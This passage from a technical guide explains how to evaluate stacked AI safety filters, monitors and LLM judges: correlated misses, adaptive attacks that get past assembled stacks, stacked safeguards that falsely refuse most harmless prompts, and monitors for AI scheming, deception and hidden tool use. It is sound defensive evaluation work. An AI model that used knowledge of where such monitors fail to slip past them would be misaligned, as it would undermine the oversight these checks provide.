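Here φ is the correlation between the two filters' misses. To calculate it, a tester scores each filter 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch on every harmful text, then correlates the two sets of scores. If φ is zero, the formula reduces to multiplying the two miss rates. With two miss rates of 10% and a φ of 0.4, the joint miss rate is 1% + 0.4 × 9%, or 4.6%.

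Alotaibi and Ahmed point out two limits of this formula. It applies only if both filters judge the same input, which they may not do if an earlier component rewrites the prompt. Also, φ can reach 1 only when the two miss rates are equal, so the same value can mean different degrees of overlap for different pairs of filters. The joint miss rate can never exceed the lower of the two miss rates.

Correlation has the opposite effect on harmless texts, where it reduces false alarms. If two filters each flag 2% of harmless texts independently, the stack flags 3.96%, but if they flag exactly the same texts, the stack flags only 2% because the second filter adds no new false alarms.

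With more than two filters, the correlations between pairs no longer determine the joint miss rate, so a forecast needs a further assumption. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026) models K checkers that all have a miss rate of p and a correlation of ρ:

joint miss rate = p^K + ρ(p − p^K).

The paper's model assumes that all the checkers give the same verdict on a share ρ of the inputs and independent verdicts on the rest. With three checkers and a miss rate p of 20%, the joint miss rate is 0.8% at a correlation ρ of 0 and 6.6% at a correlation of 0.3. In the second case, more checkers would hardly help, because the joint miss rate can't fall below ρp, which is 6%. The paper's simulations match the formula, but this only confirms that its program follows the model and leaves open whether real checkers behave this way.

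### Why separately built filters miss the same texts

Engineers studied the same problem in the 1980s, when they ran several independently written versions of a program in the hope that the versions would not all fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why independent development doesn't guarantee independent failures. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. Two versions chosen independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs,

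P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The multiplication argument accounts for only the first term. The variance is zero if every input is equally difficult. It is positive if some inputs are harder than others for everyone, even if the versions share no code or designers.

Littlewood and Miller generalised the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) to versions developed by different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

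P(both fail) = E[θ_1] E[θ_2] + Cov(θ_1, θ_2).

The covariance is large if the same inputs are hard for both filters. It can be negative if inputs that are hard for one are easy for the other, and the pair then does better than multiplication predicts. This is the theoretical reason for combining filters that work in different ways.

Popov and Strigini (1998) note in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems* that both models describe what to expect on average from a randomly chosen pair. A tester has two particular filters, whose misses may overlap more or less than average, so the tester has to measure the overlap.

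### An example with easy and hard prompts

Suppose a tester has 1,000 harmful prompts, of which 900 are easy to recognise and 100 are hard. Filter one catches 98% of the easy prompts and 30% of the hard ones. Filter two catches 95% and 20%. Within each group, their misses are independent. The expected numbers of misses are:

| | Easy (900) | Hard (100) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter one misses | 18 | 70 | 88 (8.8%) |
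| Filter two misses | 45 | 80 | 125 (12.5%) |
| Both miss | 0.9 | 56 | 56.9 (5.7%) |

The two filters have miss rates of 8.8% and 12.5%. In sequence they miss 5.7%, about five times the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. Nearly all of the joint misses are hard prompts. The filters' misses are independent within each group of prompts, but their correlation φ across all prompts is 0.49.

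Filter two has a recall of 87.5% on the original sample. In the stack, it helps only by catching prompts that filter one lets through. There are 88 of these, and 70 are hard. Filter two catches about 31 of the 88, or 35%. Filter one has in effect changed filter two's test data, so a developer who tested filter two on the full sample would greatly overestimate what it adds.

Now suppose that half of the prompts are hard:

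| | 900 easy, 100 hard | 500 easy, 500 hard |
|---|---|---|
| Filter one misses | 8.8% | 36.0% |
| Filter two misses | 12.5% | 42.5% |
| Predicted by multiplication | 1.1% | 15.3% |
| Both miss | 5.7% | 28.1% |

The filters haven't changed, but the stack now misses 28.1% of harmful prompts. A tester couldn't have corrected the prediction with a fixed factor, because the true figure is about five times the prediction for the first mix and less than twice the prediction for the second. With a share h of hard prompts, the difference between the true and predicted joint miss rates is

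h(1 − h) × d_1 × d_2,

where d_1 and d_2 are the differences between each filter's miss rates on hard and easy prompts, here 0.68 and 0.75. The difference is greatest when half of the prompts are hard and disappears when all of them are. At that point φ is zero and multiplication gives the right answer, but the stack misses 56%. A low correlation is therefore no evidence that a stack catches much.

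Recall alone isn't enough to choose the second filter, because a different one with the same recall could do much better in the stack. Suppose it missed 120 of the 900 easy prompts and only 5 of the 100 hard ones. Its miss rate would still be 12.5%, but the stack would miss only about 0.6% of the original sample, because the new filter would catch most of the prompts that filter one misses.

A tester who has only separate results for each filter can get a better estimate by multiplying the miss rates within each corpus or category, then averaging the products according to the expected mix. In this example that gives the correct 5.7%, because the two groups capture all the variation in difficulty. Real categories contain both easy and hard texts, so some of the error would remain. To avoid it, the tester has to run the assembled stack on more than one mix of inputs.

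### Rules and language-model judges

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested the multiplication argument on 1,119 proposed actions by AI agents, such as commands that delete data or expose a password. One filter was a rule layer of 174 text patterns. The others were four language models prompted as judges: GPT-5.5 and three Claude models from Anthropic. The harmful set consists of the 560 actions that should be blocked. These are the results for four of the pairs, with predictions calculated from the individual miss rates:

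| | Miss rates alone | Predicted joint miss rate | Observed joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet | 10.5% and 17.0% | 1.8% | 8.8% |
| Rule layer and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Rule layer and Claude Sonnet | 13.4% and 17.0% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

Two judges together missed about five times as many actions as multiplying their individual miss rates would predict, while the rule layer and a judge came close to the prediction. Choosing judges from different companies didn't make their misses independent. Yang added a judge from DeepSeek on two of the three corpora, and its misses were significantly correlated with those of all four other judges.

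To compare stacks, Yang converts each joint miss rate into an equivalent number of independent layers,

n_mult = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the filters' own miss rates. Haiku and Opus are worth 1.3 layers and the rule layer with Opus 2.1. Even complete overlap can give a value above 1 if the miss rates differ, so Yang reports that minimum next to each result. The measure describes only overlap, and two poor filters can score close to 2.

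The judges could answer "review", which refers the action to a person. GPT-5.5 gave this answer for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, far more than any other filter. If "review" counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 misses 1.4% of the harmful actions, and GPT-5.5 and Opus together miss 6. If it counts as a miss, these figures rise to 9.8% and 27. Changing how "review" was counted reversed five of the study's conclusions, and in each case GPT-5.5 looked better when "review" counted as a catch. Counting it as a catch is right only if someone reviews these actions in time, and the study has no data on human reviewers.

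Under the stricter rule, all four judges missed the same 19 of the 560 actions. If their misses had been independent, the expected number would have been about 0.16. Adding the rule layer reduced the 19 to 2.

A filter's own accuracy didn't predict how much it improved a stack of filters. An extra pack of rules for cloud commands cut the rule layer's miss rate by about a fifth, from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting "review" as a miss. But adding the pack didn't lower the miss rate of any stack of three judges, because the judges had already caught the actions that the new rules caught.

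#### Results by corpus

The pooled results conceal large differences between the three corpora. The counts for individual corpora below come from combining the paper's published figures, with "review" counted as a catch:

| | Harmful actions | Rule layer misses | Rule layer and Opus both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal corpus | 129 | 8 (6.2%) | 0 |
| Later corpus by the same project | 344 | 21 (6.1%) | 6 |
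| External corpus | 87 | 46 (52.9%) | 1 |

The rule layer's developers had tuned its rules on the internal corpus. When an action in the later corpus exposed a gap, they added a rule and kept the action in the corpus. Both miss rates of about 6% were therefore measured on examples that helped shape the rules. The rule layer missed more than half of the harmful actions in the external corpus, which covers cloud services, network traffic and other areas that the default rules weren't written for.

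In twelve paired comparisons, Yang also tested stacks that combined a rule layer with a judge against stacks of two judges. When "review" counted as a miss, the stack with the rule layer was significantly better in all twelve comparisons on the later corpus, but was favoured in only one on the external corpus. When "review" counted as a catch, it was favoured in none of the external comparisons, and six were ties. The published correlations imply that, under this second scoring, each judge missed between one and four of the 87 external actions, so the rule layer had very little left to catch.

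This pattern also means that the rule layer and a judge may be less independent than they appear in the pooled data. The rule layer did badly on the external corpus, where the judges did well, and much better on the other two, where Opus made nearly all of its mistakes. Pooling the corpora combines these opposite results and lowers the measured correlation. On the later corpus alone, multiplying the miss rates of the rule layer and Opus predicts about three joint misses, but six were observed.

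Yang's own analysis by corpus gives similar evidence. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that one filter is equally likely to miss whether or not the other does. For the four pairs with the rule layer, the pooled odds ratios range from 0.72 to 2.19, but after adjustment for corpus they range from 1.74 to 3.96. None of the adjusted values is statistically significant, so the data are compatible with independence within each corpus, but all four are above 1, which would suggest overlapping misses. The pooled data may match the multiplication rule partly because of the mix of corpora.

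There are too few joint misses to establish that the rule layer and the judges err independently. With seven joint misses in 560, the 95% interval for the joint miss rate of the rule layer and Opus runs from about 0.5% to 2.6%. This is below the interval for Haiku and Opus, which runs from about 3.5% to 7.4% around a rate of 5.2%, but a lower rate does not establish independence. Yang had planned an equivalence test that required the odds ratio to lie between 0.5 and 2, and no pair passed after correction for multiple tests. For the rule layer and GPT-5.5, the 90% interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.31 to 10.02. Yang therefore claims only to have detected no correlation between the rule layer's misses and the judges'.

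Yang got a less favourable result when scoring the rule layer and three judges on 558 examples of risky command-line code from another team's corpus. The rule layer missed 431 examples, and each judge missed between 336 and 407. On a scale where 0 is complete overlap and 1 is independence, pairs with the rule layer scored between 0.43 and 0.49 and pairs of judges between 0.11 and 0.19, with "review" counted as a miss. Pairs with the rule layer had scored between 0.86 and 1.10 on the original corpora. Combining a rule layer with a judge was still better than combining two judges, but the rule layer and the judges were much less independent than they had appeared on the original corpora.

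Yang also wrote the reports that introduced the rule layer, and all three main corpora come from that project. The results on the outside code are therefore especially useful, although that corpus has no harmless examples. None of these tests used actions adapted to get past the filters.

### Harmless prompts in an assembled stack

Multiplying or combining separate results assumes that each filter behaves the same way in the stack as it does alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that this assumption can fail badly on harmless prompts. They assembled seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B: two filters that look for unusual text, the two probes discussed earlier in connection with thresholds, a guard model, a system prompt that encourages refusals, and a method that runs the model on several slightly scrambled copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote. They counted a false refusal whenever a harmless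 prompt got no answer, whether a filter blocked it or the model refused.

| | 100 matched harmless prompts | 400 OR-Bench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Model with no safeguards | 8% | 16% |
| Guard model alone | 26% | 35% |
| Refusal-encouraging prompt alone | 39% | 86% |
| Refused in at least one separate test | 60% | 90% |
| Assembled stack | 83% | 99.5% |

The assembled stack refused every prompt that at least one safeguard had refused when tested alone. On the matched set, it also refused 23 prompts that no safeguard had refused alone, which would not happen if the safeguards only blocked or passed prompts.

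This is probably because two of the safeguards change how the model generates its answer. The system prompt makes the model more likely to refuse, and the voting method replaces the original prompt with scrambled copies. In the stack, the model receives scrambled prompts together with instructions that encourage refusals, a combination that neither separate test included. Without the guard model, the other six safeguards still refused 82% of the matched prompts, compared with 56% when their separate results are combined, so the guard model is not the main cause.

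Alotaibi and Ahmed add that the probes read activations that the other safeguards have already altered. This claim is harder to reconcile with their description of the stack, in which the probes check the raw prompt before the other safeguards act. Logs of which component refused each prompt would show whether the probes contributed.

The paper also compares the 60% with the 81% expected if the safeguards refused independently, and concludes that their false refusals overlap. However, each of the seven individual rates includes the model's own 8% refusal rate, so the 81% counts it seven times. Counting it once, and treating each safeguard's additional refusals as independent, gives about 68%, so the overlap is probably smaller than the paper suggests.

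The stack would probably refuse a smaller share of ordinary messages than of these deliberately difficult prompts. The experiment also provides little evidence about stacks of filters that don't change the prompt or how the model generates its answer, such as a prompt classifier followed by a response classifier. For those stacks, combining the filters' separate verdicts on the same inputs should give the same result as running the filters together, apart from randomness in the model's answers. The comparison was uninformative on the more cautious Llama 2 because the model already refused half of the matched prompts without safeguards, and the safeguards tested separately together accounted for refusals of all of them.

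#### Three quantities that a stack test can estimate

Part of the difficulty in comparing studies of stacks is that they measure different things. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities:

| Quantity | What the filters have in common in the test | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability to a request | The harmful request, reworded separately for each filter | Whether an attacker can get the same request past each filter |
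| Joint failure on a prompt | The exact prompt | How often the filters miss the same text |
| Residual of the assembled stack | Inputs sent to, or adapted to, the complete stack | What the deployed system lets through |

The formula with φ applies to joint failure on a prompt. It doesn't apply to shared vulnerability, because an attacker may defeat each filter with a different wording that the other would catch. Two filters could therefore share every vulnerability without ever missing the same prompt. Neither joint failure nor shared vulnerability determines the residual of the assembled stack, where an attacker has to find one wording that gets past every component, and the components may affect each other.

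In every informative comparison, harmful requests succeeded more often in adaptive attacks on the assembled stacks than predicted from separate attacks on each safeguard.

### Escalation instead of blocking

Some systems use a filter that needs little compute to decide which texts a more compute-intensive filter should check. The probe paired with a prompted Gemini model, described earlier, is one example. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger system that Anthropic designed to prevent its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

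The previous system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), was a stack in the usual sense, with separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output, either of which could block the exchange. But harm in an answer can be hard to recognise without the prompt, so Cunningham and colleagues trained exchange classifiers, which read the two together while the model is still writing. Because running a capable classifier on every exchange took 50% more compute than the previous system, they split the work into two stages.

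In the final design, a linear probe reads the activations of the protected model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, during every exchange. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. It then combines the two scores,

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score,

and refuses if the result is too high. An exchange below the probe's threshold never reaches the second stage.

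This reverses the arithmetic of a stack. For the whole system,

recall = share of harmful exchanges escalated × share of those flagged at the end,

and the false positive rate is the same product for harmless exchanges. A miss at either stage is final, while a false alarm at the first stage costs only some extra computing. If the two filters in the easy and hard example formed a system in which both had to flag a prompt, they would catch about 844 of the 1,000, compared with 943 if either could block. Correlated misses would help such a system, because independent ones would reduce the catch to about 798.

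A designer can compensate by setting the first threshold low. In an earlier version, whose first stage was a small language model, Cunningham and colleagues chose a threshold that sent the vast majority of their internal attack examples to the second stage. How well that threshold works on later attacks depends on how well those examples represent them. If the first stage escalates only 60% of a new kind of harmful exchange, the system's recall on that kind can't exceed 60%, however good the second stage is.

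The final system ran for a month alongside real traffic without acting on its verdicts. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05%, or roughly one in 110 of the escalated exchanges. The table compares it with its predecessors. The last column counts attacks by paid testers that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight prohibited questions:

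| | Computing cost (previous system = 100) | Production traffic refused | Serious failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two language-model stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The reduction in compute is very large and easy to verify from the design, because the classifier that needs the most compute checks only a small share of the traffic. The other improvements are less certain. The paper compares the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported for the original system, but its reimplementation of that system refused 0.073%, and two intermediate versions refused less than the final one. Because the traffic had no labels, the 0.05% is an upper limit on the share of all exchanges wrongly refused, and it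 can't be used to estimate how many harmful exchanges the system missed.

The ranking by serious failures is also based on small counts. At the previous system's rate, testers would have found on average about 3.7 failures in 198,000 queries, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also protected different models, and the testers' questions and rewards changed between some campaigns. The results support the claim that the cheaper system held up well under extensive testing, but they don't clearly show that it is more robust than the others.

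Cunningham and colleagues also looked at why the probe and the Haiku classifier work well together. On about 7,000 exchanges from human attack tests, the rank correlation with the Haiku classifier's scores was lower for the probe than for a smaller language-model classifier. Averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku classifier's also let fewer attacks succeed than averaging the scores of the two language-model classifiers. This fits Yang's finding that filters that work differently overlap less. But a correlation between scores doesn't show how often both filters miss the same attack at their thresholds, and the researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same data they used to compare the pairs. The probe alone also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the language-model classifiers did, a difference that an average over general traffic might hide.

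### A procedure for testing a stack

A test of several filters in sequence needs to record every filter's verdict on every input, which shows where the filters overlap. It also needs to record the complete system's result, which shows what the user would receive.

1. Choose several harmful and several harmless corpora, including at least one of each that nobody used to train or tune any of the filters. Freeze all thresholds beforehand, as in a test of a single filter.
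2. Switch off blocking and run every filter on every input. Log the verdict, the score, the threshold, the corpus and the model version.
3. Switch blocking back on and run the same inputs through the complete stack in its deployed order. Log the final outcome and the component that blocked or refused.
4. Run the same inputs through the language model with no filters, so that its own refusals aren't credited to the stack.
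5. For each corpus, calculate the results in the table below, and only then calculate any overall average.
6. Compare the complete run with the result that the separate verdicts imply, and investigate every input on which they differ.

In the deployed system, a prompt filter may stop the model from answering, which leaves the response filter with nothing to check. To test the response filter on those prompts, the tester has to generate the answers in a closed environment. In a system with escalation, the tester should also run the second stage on exchanges that the first stage would have let through. Otherwise the tester can't tell from the log whether the second stage would have caught them.

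For the harmful half of a corpus, the report could look like this, using the easy and hard example:

| | 900 easy, 100 hard | 500 easy, 500 hard |
|---|---|---|
| Filter one misses | 8.8% | 36.0% |
| Filter two misses | 12.5% | 42.5% |
| Only filter one catches | 6.8% | 14.5% |
| Only filter two catches | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Both miss | 5.7% | 28.1% |

The rows for catches by only one filter show how many catches the stack would lose without that filter. Filter two catches 87.5% of harmful prompts in the first mix, but removing it would let through only 3.1% more. To decide whether that justifies the extra computation and false alarms, an operator also needs to know how many harmless prompts are flagged by filter two alone.

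If a filter can return "review", the report should give two sets of results, one counting that output as a catch and one counting it as a miss, unless the operator can show that people handle all such cases before any harm occurs. The report should also give the number of referrals, because a filter that sends every input to a reviewer would have perfect recall when referrals count as catches.

Joint misses are rare in a good stack, so testing the stack takes many more harmful examples than testing one filter. None of Yang's 129 harmful actions in the internal corpus got past both the rule layer and a judge, but the true joint miss rate could still be as high as 2.3%, with 95% confidence. Measuring a joint miss rate of 1% to within 0.3 percentage points takes about 4,200 independent harmful examples from each corpus. With fewer examples, the tester should report the number of joint misses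 next to the percentage and read every one, because a few similar misses may reveal a gap that the percentage would not.

Testers should also record which model version responded. In Yang's logs, the provider answered 50 of the 112 batches sent to the Opus judge with an older version than the one requested. The older version judged 79% of the harmful actions in the external corpus but only 32% of those in the internal one. Without the log, nobody would have known that a difference between the corpora could have come from the change of model. The tester should repeat the complete run after any change to the model version, a filter, its threshold or the order of the filters, because the old joint miss rate was measured on a different system.

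## Checking the result on live traffic and reporting it

The easiest check on live traffic is to have reviewers read the messages the classifier flags. Their labels give precision. If 200 of 500 flagged messages are harmful, precision is 40%. But these labels can't give recall, which also depends on how many harmful messages the classifier missed, because the reviewers don't see those messages.

### Estimating recall from flagged and unflagged messages

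To estimate recall, reviewers also have to label a random sample of unflagged messages. This is a form of stratified sampling, in which the tester splits the traffic into groups, samples each group separately and scales the results up to the size of the group. If group h has N_h messages, and reviewers label n_h of them and find k_h harmful, then

estimated harmful messages in group h = N_h × k_h / n_h.

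Suppose a classifier flags 5,000 of 1,000,000 messages:

| | Messages | Labelled | Found harmful | Weight | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,000 | 500 | 200 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Unflagged | 995,000 | 5,000 | 2 | 199 | 398 |

The weight, N_h / n_h, is the number of messages each labelled message represents. Estimated recall is 2,000 out of 2,398, or 83%. Without the weights, the count would be 200 catches and 2 misses, for a recall of 99%. The same table gives a prevalence of 0.24% and a false positive rate of 0.30%.

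Most of the uncertainty in recall comes from the two misses. The 95% interval for the number of missed harmful messages runs from about 48 to 1,437, so recall could be from 58% to 98%. Uncertainty in precision changes the recall estimate by less than two percentage points. If reviewers labelled 50,000 unflagged messages and found 20 harmful, the interval for recall would narrow to 76–89%. If they found none in 5,000, the classifier could still have missed about 600 harmful messages, which would put recall at 77%.

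If reviewers wrongly marked 0.1% of the harmless messages in the unflagged sample as harmful, they would add about five false cases to the two real ones, and estimated recall would fall from 83% to 59%. A second reviewer should therefore check every message labelled harmful in that sample.

### Sampling by a second classifier's score

A second classifier can help reviewers focus on unflagged messages that are more likely to be harmful. Suppose they label 2,000 of the 10,000 unflagged messages it scores highest and 3,000 of the other 985,000. If 350 of the 398 missed messages are among the 10,000, the standard error of the estimated number of misses falls from about 281 with random sampling to about 131. Random sampling would need more than four times as many labels to match this.

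In this example, reviewers would probably find about 70 harmful messages in the high-scoring group and none in the low-scoring group. They would then estimate 350 misses and a recall of 85%. If the low-scoring group contained no harmful messages, the 95% interval for recall would be about 82–88%. But finding none in a sample of 3,000 is compatible with up to about 980 harmful messages in the whole low-scoring group, in which case recall could be as low as 60%.

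The narrow interval is therefore valid only if the second classifier gives high scores to nearly all the harm that the first one missed. That is doubtful, because classifiers often miss the same texts, as Yang found with pairs of language-model judges. The high-scoring sample can still rule out the most optimistic values for recall, since 70 confirmed misses make 95% implausible whatever the low-scoring group contains.

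### What OpenAI found in its traffic

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI sampled production traffic to build its moderation classifier. OpenAI scored a large random sample of messages with the latest version of the classifier, then selected some for labelling at random, some from those scoring above a threshold, and some from those scoring closest to 0.5. About 40% of the messages selected this way had at least one undesired label, compared with 3.4% in a purely random selection. For self-harm, the shares were 1.85% and 0.09%.

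The selection was meant to collect training data. A tester could use the same kind of selection to estimate recall, but only with weights like those in the worked example. The figures from random selection are also imprecise. The experiment added about 6,000 randomly selected messages, so 0.09% probably represents five cases of self-harm, with a 95% interval from about 0.03% to 0.19%. Elsewhere in the paper, the share of prompts that included self-harm is 0.04%, which is within that interval.

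Markov and colleagues also measured how poorly training on public data prepared a classifier for OpenAI's traffic. These are average precision scores on production data:

| Training data | Self-harm | Hateful content |
|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.063 | 0.417 |
| Plus 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.086 | 0.551 |
| Plus 60,000 production examples | 0.621 | 0.843 |

They suggest that the public texts were too different from production messages, which were usually much longer and often included worked examples for the model to follow. Many of the public texts were short posts from sources such as Twitter. The gains are large, but the self-harm scores may be based on very few cases. The paper describes a validation set of about 5,500 production messages, and a random draw of that size would contain about five cases of self-harm. If OpenAI chose the messages by score instead,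 there would be more cases, but average precision would no longer reflect performance on ordinary traffic.

OpenAI withheld its production test set for privacy and legal reasons, so the paper's comparison with the Perspective API uses public data. The paper's results show, however, that public data can be a poor substitute for production traffic.

### False refusals on test sets and in production

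Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) shows how much false refusals can differ between test sets and production. The study ran its input and output classifiers for chemical-weapons information on several sets of mostly harmless inputs:

| Inputs | Result |
|---|---|
| 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% more refused |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test | 1.50% flagged |
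| 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry | 3.4% more refused |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level test | 26.05% flagged |

The rate on GPQA is almost 70 times the increase in production. Both can be correct, because few Claude.ai users ask graduate-level chemistry questions. An operator of a general chatbot would mostly care about the first row, while a company that sells a research assistant to chemists should expect a rate closer to the one in the last row. The WildChat rate may be slightly too low, because Anthropic also used WildChat conversations to set the thresholds.

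Anthropic describes the 0.38% increase as not statistically significant, but that doesn't mean the classifiers added no refusals. The increase amounts to 19 of 5,000 conversations. If the test used the same conversations and answers with and without the classifiers, the classifiers could only add refusals, so they caused all 19. The 95% interval for the increase would then run from about 0.23% to 0.59%. The conversations had no labels, so some of the 19 may have been correct refusals. The same is true of the 0.05% of traffic that the later system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged.

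### How system cards describe their data

Developers publish system cards with new models to report safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses production data in two ways. The first is a set of difficult conversations, chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. OpenAI warns that error rates on this set do not represent average traffic. It also ran the test without the safeguards used in production, so the scores measure only the model's own answers, not the performance of a classifier or of the model with its safeguards.

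The table of scores leaves out the number of conversations and the confidence intervals, which readers need to interpret the scores. The extremism scores are consistent with a test set of 53 conversations. If that is the size, the drop from 1.000 for GPT-5.4 to 0.925 for GPT-5.5 amounts to four conversations. The gore scores are consistent with a set of 65, which would give the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, a 95% interval of about 0.59 to 0.80 around its score of 0.708.

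The test also changed between versions. In the earlier card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported a score of 0.868 for hate and traced the low result to requests to translate hateful text, which its policy allows. The GPT-5.6 card merges hate with harassment and gives GPT-5.5 a score of 1.000. The scores for three older models are the same in both cards, which suggests they come from the old test. A reader comparing the columns could mistake a change in the test for an improvement in the model.

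The second use of production data is closer to a random sample. OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final answer to each, and labelled the answers automatically. From these labels, OpenAI forecast, for example, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would break the harassment policy. To check the method, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own past traffic. The simulated and actual rates differed by a median factor of 1.2, with larger errors in the rarer categories. This comparison checks the simulation but not the automatic labels, which OpenAI says may be imprecise for rare behaviour.

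The card also reports that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. That figure alone can't show how much recall improved, because blocks also increase when there are more false alarms or more attacks.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely to challenging requests "drawn from production and adversarial human red-teaming". To judge how far that result applies to ordinary use, a reader needs to know the proportion of requests from each source, their dates, how they were selected and whether they overlap with the training data. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI amended it to clarify which of its alignment tests it had constructed after training. Those tests measure the model's behaviour, but readers of a classifier's results also need to know which tests were constructed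 after training.

### Noticing that traffic has changed

A live estimate of recall goes out of date when the traffic changes. Operators can monitor the share of messages flagged without any labels, but it combines several quantities:

flag rate = rπ + f(1 − π),

where r is recall, π is prevalence and f is the false positive rate. In the worked example, the flag rate is 0.5%, of which 0.2 points are harmful messages and 0.3 points are false alarms. If recall fell by half, the flag rate would only drop to 0.4%, and an operator might conclude that attacks had become rarer. An increase to 0.6% could come from more harm or from more false alarms. A change in the flag rate is therefore a reason to label a new sample, but a steady rate is weak evidence that the classifier still works.

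Message length, language and the distribution of scores can reveal other changes. A more general check is to train a simple classifier to distinguish harmless test examples from recent live messages. If its AUC on held-out texts is close to 0.5, it cannot tell the two apart. A high AUC shows that they differ, though the difference may be as trivial as a new date format. Reviewers can then label the live messages that least resemble the test set and check whether the safety classifier makes more mistakes on them.

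### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

An operator can also add a detector that flags individual inputs as unfamiliar. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested this with a benchmark called MOOD. They trained their own guard models on a restricted dataset and tested them on seven kinds of failure excluded from it, so they did not have to guess what an existing guard model had already seen.

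They combined the guard model with two detectors. One calculates perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts a text. The other uses the Mahalanobis distance,

d(x) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)),

where h is the guard model's activations for conversation x, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of its activations for safe training conversations. The distance is large when the activations differ from those for safe conversations in directions that normally vary little. The final score is the guard model's score plus a multiple of the detectors' score. Feng and colleagues chose the largest multiple that did not reduce recall on familiar harm, and set the threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

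These are the recalls for a guard model with 9 billion parameters:

| | Guard model alone | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of harm | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy (agreeing with the user) | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Deception about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
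| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar kinds | 31.3% | 39.2% |

The published average includes the familiar harm in the first row. Excluding it lowers both averages but raises the improvement from 7 points to about 8. Jailbreaks account for over 40% of that improvement. The detectors barely helped with insecure code or deception about tools. Feng and colleagues found that a few unusual words have little effect on the average perplexity of a long conversation, the same dilution problem that affected probes on long prompts.

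Unfamiliar inputs can also be harmless. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them, but adding the Mahalanobis detector raised the false positive rate to 98.4%. Using perplexity instead gave a rate of 10.9%, with recall nearly as high. Giving the Mahalanobis detector 20 safe Swahili examples cut its rate to 7.6% without reducing average recall. That is still well above the 1% target, and someone has to notice the false alarms before adding the examples. The benchmark has no harmful Swahili conversations, so it can't show whether the guard model works in Swahili or flags nothing in that language.

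### Predicting mistakes without labels

*CorrectGuard* addresses the case in which nobody may read the live messages. It trains a second model on public labelled data to estimate the probability that a guardrail's decision is correct, given the text x and the decision ŷ:

c(x, ŷ) = P(y = ŷ | x, ŷ).

The paper tests this on three guard models, holding out each of 13 datasets in turn. The baseline is to assume that every decision is correct, which is right as often as the guard model is. For Granite Guardian, the baseline is right 58% of the time, averaged over the datasets, while GPT-5.4, prompted with ten labelled examples, judged 84% of the decisions correctly. For the other two guard models, the baseline is right 68% and 69% of the time, and the best prompted versions improved on it by 11 and 14 points.

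These gains are not necessarily specific to error prediction, because with only two possible labels, predicting that a decision is wrong amounts to choosing the other label. The correctness model is therefore a second safety classifier, and its implied labels are 84% accurate. Having GPT-5.4 label the texts directly would show whether knowing the guard model's decision improves accuracy.

The gains also come from datasets on which the guard models make many mistakes. In the worked example, the classifier is wrong on about 0.34% of a million live messages. A correctness model would have to be wrong less often than that to do better than assuming every decision is right. With Granite Guardian, two of the three prompted versions improved on 11 of the 13 datasets but not on OpenOrca, the only purely harmless one.

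The paper therefore recommends using the scores to rank decisions, not to estimate live accuracy. Among the models that output probabilities, even the best had an average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy. Ranking worked better. Depending on the guard model, an operator could keep 24% to 36% of decisions at a 10% error rate and send the rest to a stronger evaluator. But measuring that error rate required labels, so an operator without them can't tell whether the same cut-off would give 10% on live traffic.

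Some privacy rules also prevent a model from processing the original text. For this case, the paper replaces each text with a noisy string of 3,072 bits. At an error rate of 10%, the operator could then keep 14.4% of decisions for one guard model and less than 2% for each of the other two.

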